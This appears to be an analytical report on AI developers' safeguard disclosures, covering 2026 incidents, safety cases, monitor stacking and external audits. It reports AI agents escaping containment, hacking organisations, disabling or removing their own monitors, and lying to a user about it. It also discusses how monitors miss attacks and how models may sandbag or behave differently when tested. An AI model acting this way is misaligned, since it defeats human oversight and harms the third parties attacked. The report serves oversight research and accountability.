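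Replaying a known incident provides weaker evidence than detecting a new one, because hindsight can't help monitors catch an unfamiliar attack. As far as OpenAI's description shows, the replay also included no ordinary traffic. A monitor that flagged everything would have produced the same early alert, but staff would soon have learned to ignore its alerts.

The replay also assumes that the monitors are connected to the evaluation, and in July they were not. It cannot show how staff would have responded, or how live agents would have behaved if they had noticed the monitoring. Thirty hours would have been enough time to stop the agents if someone had read the alert and acted. But according to OpenAI's October account, alerts outside frontier training are limited to office hours, so an alert over a weekend could go unread for more than 30 hours.

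It is also unclear which escape OpenAI counted from. According to the technical report's timeline, agents in the July evaluations first reached the public internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert half an hour after they reached the internet would have come about three days before they obtained the data, so OpenAI probably counted from a later event. It may have had a good reason, such as a narrower definition of an escape, but readers need to know the starting point to tell whether the monitors missed the first contact.

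OpenAI's test of auto-review is probably better evidence, because the company already offered that system to customers, so hindsight probably influenced the result less. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. This suggests that it could have interrupted the attack if OpenAI had switched it on.

To make a replay more convincing, OpenAI could stop adjusting its monitors and then run them on records from incidents not used to develop or adjust them, mixed with a large amount of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's records of its own incidents would be suitable. An outsider could choose the mixture and count missed attacks and false alarms.

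### September: a new escape that the monitors caught

The September incident tested the expanded monitoring that OpenAI had announced in August, with its 30-minute target for alerts. A model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

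Here the monitoring worked as OpenAI had said it would. This is stronger evidence than the replay because the monitors were running on live activity and people responded. But it is only one case, and a monitor that caught half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching this one. There is also a selection problem, since an escape that the monitors missed might never have become public.

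The 18 minutes measure the time until someone began to review the alert, not until the model lost its internet access. According to Business Today, the training run continued while the team investigated. Starting a review quickly helps, but a model can do a lot of damage during the investigation.

Containment was the safeguard that failed. In August OpenAI had described several layers of new controls to keep high-risk workloads off the internet, and said it was investing in automated tests of those controls using its own models. The plan was sensible but included no results. Readers would have learned more about the risk from a figure for how often OpenAI's own test agents got out than from a list of the new controls.

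### October: agents that switched off their oversight

In September, OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it was "deploying misalignment monitoring broadly". It also reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour.

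The October cases involved Astra and another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes agents doing ordinary engineering work, with no sign that they were trying to attack anything. One suppressed a monitor's alerts, so the monitor kept recording findings but nobody was told. The other removed a monitor while moving software to a new setup. It reported that the work was finished without mentioning the monitor, and when the user asked, it denied having removed it.

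OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI's late October claim that it monitored all its coding agents could therefore have been true even while those agents created unmonitored deployments. The claim has a similar flaw to the March figure, since both describe only the coverage of the coding agents' own traffic.

The cases also appear to include missed detection. OpenAI already required auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, but it evidently did not prevent these changes. The same kind of system had done well on the records of the Hugging Face incident, so success on a known attack may not carry over to a new one. OpenAI has since given auto-review specific instructions about monitoring, so it would probably do well on a replay of the October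 cases too.

The response was also weak. OpenAI didn't give either case its top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic system stopped the runs. This casts doubt on the value of the March statement that no real conversation had triggered the top level, since an agent can remove a monitor and deny doing so without reaching that level.

An early sign of the problem came in July, when Reuters reported that models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said after the October cases that it still had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It now plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload.

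### Anthropic's open test environments

Anthropic's February risk report described its monitoring of internal coding agents at length. By May, David Rein, an outside tester from METR, had found weaknesses, including some cloud jobs that were not monitored, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). His findings were a useful warning that coverage was incomplete, but they did not identify the gap that led to the incidents.

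The blogger thezvi reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that a miscommunication gave Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations full internet access 141,006 times. In three cases a model broke into real organisations, at first treating them as part of the exercise. It stopped in one case after recognising that the target was real, but continued in the other two. In one of these attacks, the model released a malicious software package that others downloaded 15 times.

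Anthropic found the cases only when OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. It must have kept enough evidence to identify them, so the main gap was that nobody had examined that evidence earlier. Sampling would have been a poor remedy. At 0.02%, the lowest rate in Anthropic's August report, a monitor would have examined about 28 of the 141,006 runs, with a 0.06% chance of including any of the three attacks. But a simple check of whether a test environment could reach the internet would probably have exposed the mistake on the first run.

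### Which figures would have exposed the gaps?

| Incident | Kind of failure | Figures that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Missing coverage, then slow response to other warnings | Share of evaluation runs monitored; share of serious alerts after which staff stopped the activity |
| September escape | Failed containment; the monitoring worked | Success rate of test agents trying to escape |
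| October cases | Missing coverage, missed detection and weak response | Share of all running workloads with a working monitor; share of attempts to disable monitoring that auto-review blocks; share of test alerts that reach a person |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Missing coverage and failed containment | Share of evaluation runs monitored; share of test environments checked for internet access before use |

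GovAI's first recommendation, reporting coverage for each type of deployment, would have been the most useful. If OpenAI's March account had included a row for hacking evaluations, OpenAI would have had to report coverage of zero or close to it, and might well have fixed the gap before publishing that figure.

However, a company can report separate rows only for the activities it has thought of, and it could easily have omitted the workloads that agents launched for themselves. A more reliable method is to start with everything the company's models produce, as recorded by the servers that run them, and calculate how much of it a monitor examined. Suppose a company's models produce 40 million coding transcripts and 10 million evaluation transcripts. If it monitors 99.9% of the coding transcripts and none of the evaluation transcripts, its overall coverage is 79.9%. Anyone who compared this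 with the advertised 99.9% would know to ask about the unmonitored transcripts.

Coverage figures would not have revealed the slow response in June. OpenAI would have had to report how many serious alerts it traced to its agents and what staff did about them. Even then, readers might have learned too late, because a quarterly report on April to June would have come out in July at the earliest, and the break-in began on 11 July. Regular tests of the response, such as planted alerts, could have revealed the weakness sooner, without waiting for a real alert.

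### Did disclosure work after all?

A more favourable reading of these events is that outsiders can identify the gaps largely because the companies described them. OpenAI published a detailed timeline showing that its staff decided not to stop an evaluation after the June alert, something outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. Its account of the July incident also led to similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI's safeguards, praised the company's candour about the model it had paused.

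linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose the July incident because Hugging Face had already gone public. This is plausible, since Hugging Face announced it five days before OpenAI did. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI published so much detail in August, or why it disclosed the October cases, which had no outside victim to expose them. OpenAI deserves credit for those disclosures, and criticism that treats every admission as proof of unusual negligence would discourage others from disclosing incidents.

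The favourable reading is much more persuasive as a defence of incident reports than of the routine safeguard reports that came before them. Researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the field would benefit from more outside visibility into AI companies before something goes wrong, not only afterwards. Outsiders did have some warning about the models, because METR (2026) found in its June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions. But to see how dangerous this was at OpenAI, readers would also have needed to know that the company had no misalignment monitors on evaluations that set its agents hard hacking tasks.

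It is also difficult to compare companies by the incidents they have disclosed. A developer that has disclosed none may have better safeguards than OpenAI or Anthropic, or it may not have searched its records. Anthropic did not know about its three attacks until OpenAI's case prompted it to check.

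## When does evidence about safeguards show that they are adequate?

Suppose a company accurately reports that its whole monitoring pipeline catches 95% of harmful actions in time to prevent damage. If its agents try to cheat on routine coding tasks 10,000 times a year and each success costs $100 to fix, the pipeline misses 500 cases and the company loses $50,000, which it can easily afford. If its agents try to copy the model's weights to an outside server twice a year, the same pipeline misses one attempt every ten years on average. That may be far too often, because nobody could take the weights back.

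To judge whether a safeguard is adequate, a reader therefore needs to know not only its detection rate but also what the threat is, how often it arises, how much harm it does if it succeeds, and how much risk somebody has decided to accept. Developers tend to describe the accepted risk in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires highly capable models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That definition sets a threshold for how bad the harm must be, but not for how unlikely safeguards must make it. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

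### The idea of a safety case

A safety case connects the figures to a conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case: an objective, such as keeping a risk below a threshold; an argument that the system meets the objective; evidence for the argument; and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The system is treated as unsafe until the developer shows that it is safe.

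Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that their designs followed specific rules, and critics thought this gave companies little reason to assess safety as a whole. A safety case has to be about outcomes, so a developer can't complete one by listing good practices. If the developer shows that it followed its own safety framework, it also has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

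Buhl and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, an objective of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No developer could demonstrate this from experience, because by the rule of thumb used earlier for synthetic attacks, it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to argue that the risk is this low using things it can measure, such as how long it takes to get past a classifier.

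*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. An inability safety case is an argument that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, while a control safety case is an argument that safeguards prevent a capable model from doing so. METR judged Anthropic's risk to be low mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, which is in effect an inability argument. Such an argument needs no evidence about monitors, but it expires when the model improves. Buhl and colleagues' example therefore requires the developer to write a new safety case after further training that uses more than 10% of the original computing power.

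### A worked argument about misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete control argument for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The example follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer specifies the threat the safeguards must address, describes the safeguards, tests them, plans how to keep testing and responding after release, and argues that the result is good enough.

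For the test, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Testers then try to get useful answers despite the safeguards. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfils and how long it takes, and scores each answer against what the unprotected model would have given. The main result is how much time the safeguards add for attackers.

A second model converts this time into risk:

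expected yearly damage = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The function p(t) gives the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Safeguards change p(t). An attacker who could get Q answers a week from an unprotected assistant needs r/Q weeks for r answers. If evading the safeguards adds E(r) weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success that much later:

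p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, each lasting 20 weeks, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. An attacker using an unprotected assistant gets 10 useful answers a week and has a 0.5% chance of success after 8 weeks and 2% after 20. If it takes 12 weeks to get 80 answers past the safeguards, an attacker makes only as much progress in 20 weeks as they would have made in 8 with the unprotected assistant.

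| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage a year | Increase due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $100 million | None |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | $500 million | $400 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |

The safeguards remove almost four-fifths of the added risk. They are adequate if the accepted increase is $500 million a year, but not if it is $300 million. With 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the increase would be $800 million and the safeguards would fail both standards, even though they would work just as well.

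The safety case itself consists of the premises below. The comments in the last column are not from Clymer and colleagues.

| Premise | Evidence offered | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the pathway studied | Experts' assessment of capability tests | Fair, if the tests covered other pathways |
| The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise | Its written policies | A promise; a record of past responses would be better |
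| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | Weaker where there are many routes to the harm |
| The safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use | A description of the differences | Strong, because an assessor can check it |
| The testers are more competent than novices, with enough resources and motivation | How the developer hired and paid them | Strong, for the same reason |
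| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that deception and tampering are unlikely | Weaker for newer models |
| The developer doesn't overestimate the time attackers lose when it bans their accounts | A separate test, adjusted by experts | Fair, though testers can't try illegal methods |
| The risk model does not underestimate the current risk | Expert judgement | **Weakest** |
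| The model also bounds the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations | Depends on the same estimates |
| The estimated risk for the next month is below the threshold | The calculation | Only as good as its inputs |
| The safeguards stay in place | Policies; no outsider seems able and motivated to remove them | Ignores the developer's own mistakes |

The risk model is the weakest premise because its most important inputs are opinions about events that have rarely happened. If the estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success were each three times too low, the true risk would be 27 times the estimate. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but developers can make all of them conservative. They also warn that too much caution would lead to false alarms and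 burden companies unnecessarily. Still, a developer using the model has to write down its guesses, which lets others dispute them.

The last premise has already failed in practice. Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers missed its contractors' traffic for eleven months even though no outsider had removed them. A developer could support this premise much better with automated checks that its safeguards are running.

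Whether the one-month response time is adequate depends on how quickly the harm can occur. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to complete their work, so responding within a month is soon enough. This argument would fail for a cyberattack that takes only an afternoon and a few answers from the model. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work.

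### Do two safeguards catch more than one?

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking several interventions to create "safety through redundancy". Stacking adds less safety when the safeguards fail in the same cases. The table shows two monitors that each miss 10 of 100 attacks.

| Of 100 attacks | If errors are independent | If most misses are shared |
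|---|---|---|
| Both monitors catch it | 81 | 88 |
| Only the first catches it | 9 | 2 |
| Only the second catches it | 9 | 2 |
| Neither catches it | 1 | 8 |

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, and an alert from either is enough to trigger a response. If their errors are independent, the second monitor misses 10% of the attacks that the first misses, so together they miss 1% of all attacks. If the second instead misses 80% of the attacks that the first misses, together they miss 8%. Two companies could therefore both truthfully report a pair of monitors with 90% recall, while one lets through eight times the share of attacks that the other does.

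Two monitors are likely to miss the same things when developers build them on the same model, train them on similar examples or give them the same transcript, which an agent may have falsified. Monitors that use different evidence, such as a transcript and a network log, should have fewer misses in common. But if nobody connects the monitors to a workload, that single mistake leaves it unmonitored.

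The arrangement of the monitors also matters. If the second monitor examines only what the first has flagged, and both must agree before anyone responds, the pair catches only the attacks in the table's top row. The second monitor reduces false alarms but can't catch attacks the first one missed, so losses accumulate as in the earlier pipeline calculation. Shared errors actually help in this arrangement, because the pair catches 88 attacks instead of 81.

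A report should therefore say whether one alert is enough, and how many attacks got past all the safeguards when the company tested them on the same attacks. Separate recall figures can't be combined without this number. The test also has to include enough attacks. If none of 100 attacks got past both monitors, the company could rule out only joint miss rates above about 3%. The result also applies only to attacks like those tested, and an attacker trying to defeat both monitors would look for errors that the monitors share.

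### What stress tests add

In a stress test, people or other AI models search for ways to defeat a safeguard, so they may find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in an ordinary test set. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none, because other testers, or the same testers with more time or information, might find one.

Longer tests are much more likely to find weaknesses. If a weakness takes 200 hours to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up in any hour, a 40-hour exercise has an 18% chance of finding it and a 600-hour exercise has a 95% chance. A thousand equally skilled users who each spent one hour would almost certainly find it. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for months after release, with testers who can look for new jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets.

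They also want the developer to hire testers with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success, and make sure they have no shares in the company or other reason to hold back. Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. The developer should not train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the routine fixes it also applies in real use. Otherwise the safeguards might end up stopping only these testers.

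How much skill and access testers need depends on the threat. A tester with no inside knowledge is a reasonable stand-in for a novice using a public product. An internal coding agent may be able to read the monitor's code, so people testing internal monitoring should be able to read it too. To test containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This matches the attacker's skill closely, but a misaligned model might not try its hardest. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it deliberately does badly in capability tests or undermines monitoring. If such a model repeatedly failed to escape, that would be weak evidence that containment works unless people or other models had also tried.

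### When tests and real use differ

Most evidence about safeguards comes from tests, so a safety case must give a reason to think that the model behaves similarly in real use. OpenAI's December 2026 post on measuring alignment discussed this problem. In the study described earlier, some models heeded warnings more often in real use than in tests. This somewhat surprised OpenAI, because one would expect models to behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. The company's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that interpreted the exercise as a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

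Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Models that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were still useful for ranking them. But a safety case has to include an estimate of how often the model will misbehave in production, which a ranking doesn't provide.

Tests can also miss whole kinds of failure. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

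Observing real use avoids the artificial setting but still leaves gaps in the evidence. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take a long time to appear, that monitors may miss them, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, observers cannot see what the model would have done next. Its staff's work may also differ from other people's. As a compromise, OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them, while another model simulates the responses of software tools. This makes comparisons fairer, but a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses.

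OpenAI also uses auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The audits are good evidence that a failure is possible. But the auditors choose the conditions most likely to produce a failure, so the results don't show how often it would occur in normal use, which is the estimate a safety case lacks most.

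Clymer and colleagues had two reasons to think that deceptive models would not invalidate their misuse tests. In 2025, models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing, and a misaligned model was unlikely to have goals that involved helping novices cause mass harm. The first reason has weakened as models have got better at recognising tests. The second is still plausible, but it doesn't apply to internal agents, because there the model itself may be the attacker. The premise that models behave in tests as they do in real use may well be the weakest one in a safety case for internal use.

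### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, after the July break-in and another escape that month, OpenAI proposed safety cases for its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

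This admission is fair, and others share the concern. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems. The News International reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and called for frontier developers to have the kind of redundant protections found in nuclear plants and busy airports (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

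OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that they call for monitoring with high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour, records that nobody can alter, and an automatic pause if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all affected runs immediately.

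These are good safeguards to require, but a safety case would also need to specify what recall counts as high and why the remaining misses are tolerable. The guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express points out that they did not cover internal or external deployment.

OpenAI extended the idea in October, after its coding agents had weakened their own oversight. Help Net Security reports that the company announced it would require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically terminate any workload that did not meet the requirement. By November, according to Raj, every research workload that involved agents needed a link to an approved safety case.

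OpenAI thus went from an aspiration to a general requirement in about six weeks, which is admirably fast. But it probably didn't solve in that time the problems that made rigour so difficult in September, which raises the question of what an approved safety case contains. Its control system can confirm that a job has an approval, which prevents staff from skipping the process, but the approval's value depends on the argument behind it. Outsiders could judge that argument better if OpenAI published each case's objective, main premises and weakest evidence.

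### Looking for confirming evidence

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people writing them begin with the conclusion. A team that wants to start a training run has to argue that the run is safe, so it has a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop once it has enough, even if it believes everything it writes. Buhl and colleagues report a related criticism, that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because good ones are very difficult to write and review. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

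Defenders of safety cases can reply that the bias comes from the company's interests and would affect any report it wrote. A safety case at least sets out its premises, so a critic can see which one lacks support, whereas a system card full of favourable results may not reveal that anything is missing. This reply is persuasive only if somebody is assigned to look for contrary evidence. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a person from outside the team that wrote the case must look for holes in the argument, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. For the July hacking evaluations, a dissenter would only have had to ask what would catch the agents if their isolated environment failed.

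The dissenter still works for the company, and may share its assumptions and its wish to finish the run. thezvi adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a case built by listing risks can omit the one that matters. He praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Outside reviewers could reduce the problem of shared assumptions and incentives, and perhaps catch some of the omitted risks. Even without them, OpenAI could publish summaries of its dissent reports with the training teams' replies. If a year of dissents never changed a decision, readers would have good reason to suspect that the dissents were a formality.

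## Who can check what developers report?

An outsider checking a developer's account of its safeguards needs access to the evidence, enough independence to report bad news, and the right to publish it. In the United States, developers still set most of these conditions themselves, because the first audits that a state law requires are not due until 2028. METR has carried out many of the published checks, and the conditions it worked under varied a good deal during 2026.

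### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, after the companies approved the non-public details it could disclose, a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements.

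METR assessed whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The assessment covered each company as a whole rather than one model at its release, so it included internal uses that a system card can leave out.

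METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that a monitor that read models' written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. METR tested whether they had to do so partly by measuring how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. It also used information about the models' architecture, which showed that none of them could carry out long chains of reasoning in any other way. The argument also depended on the companies not having deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable, and for this METR relied on the companies' statements. METR found that the monitoring systems caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and had weaknesses that a skilled person could exploit.

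METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worrying results were more likely to withdraw, the public report would make the industry look safer than it was.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR marked a redaction only if it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

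These choices probably affected the details more than the main conclusion, which METR stands by. But they removed much of what a regulator or customer would want to know, such as which company had the weakest monitoring.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no repeat had appeared by early December. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers only public models. It reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This makes a repeat more urgent, because METR's reassurance in the spring rested partly on what the agents were unable to do.

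### Government testers and incident investigators

The table compares the Frontier Risk Report with four other ways for outsiders to see non-public evidence. It lists Anthropic's embedded evaluators separately from OpenAI's because their terms differ.

| Route | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, raw chains of thought, information about monitoring | No payment, but companies could leave silently | METR controlled the report; companies controlled their non-public details |
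| Government testers | Non-public classifiers and, in some pilots, internal documents | Public bodies that depend on voluntary access | Governments decide, and may publish nothing |
| Hugging Face review | Six days on site, with a large volume of records | No payment; OpenAI invited the reviewers | METR published a detailed report |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment staff | No payment; Anthropic chose the evaluator | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
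| Assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, data, documents and staff | OpenAI chose the assessors and approves many of their contacts | Public reports planned |
| Formal audit, as proposed | Set by the level of assurance | Rules on payment, disclosure and changing jobs | Public summary; full report to the board and sometimes a regulator |

Government testers have a strong claim to independence because they don't compete with the companies or need them as customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits British and American government testing with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. The testers also defeated non-public classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared with them, which allowed the companies to improve those classifiers.

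The public learns much less from this route, especially since the US administration reportedly told its testing body to stop publishing assessments. Brundage and colleagues add that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep pace with the industry. They propose that private auditors do most of the auditing while governments accredit and supervise them, much as in financial auditing. This would also keep any one institution from controlling the scrutiny of AI.

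Governments can test a classifier before release, but investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to reconstruct what had already happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit were initially given two days on OpenAI's premises, later extended to six, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

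The review was still valuable because it gave the public an account of the incident that OpenAI had not written alone. But three people working for six days can't rule out much. A few clear records were enough to establish that agents had cooperated in the attack. It was harder to establish what was absent from the records, because an AI analyst leaves no sign when it overlooks a message.

METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August under stricter terms. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices with its staff present. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had redacted anything. OpenAI told the evaluators that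 it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it with "employee-like access". By December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun a narrower programme.

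Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too sensitive to publish. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

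Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluators and needs permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier to judge how freely it could report on its work at Anthropic.

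For its first assessment with this closer access, METR investigated for 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

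METR could disclose this and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know how much of the argument they can't see. They would not have known that under the terms of the OpenAI exercise. The redactions also suggest that deep access and full publication are hard to combine, since an evaluator who sees more will see more trade secrets.

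In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This willingness to disagree with its host is better evidence of METR's independence than any contract term. However, both publications concern how quickly AI is speeding up research, so they reveal little about how well Anthropic's monitors work.

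OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run
- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice
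- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it discovers

METR's and Apollo's assessments are the most relevant to safeguard reports. OpenAI says that work like the training run METR will examine gets some of its fullest monitoring, so METR may be able to check that claim against the records. A good result would not show that monitoring works equally well elsewhere.

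Critics object that this is much less access than an employee has. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

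In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. This seems right. The assessors still have substantial access, including to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, so they should be able to test many technical claims. They are less likely to learn that staff ignored an alert, since the people who know may not be on the list.

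### Four levels of audit

Embedded evaluators negotiate their terms one company at a time. Brundage and colleagues want a more standard process, in which auditors check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against agreed standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has verified and how much they have taken on trust. The table's monitoring column applies these levels to a claim such as "we monitor 99% of our agents' activity".

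| Level | Access and time | What the auditor could conclude about the claim | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
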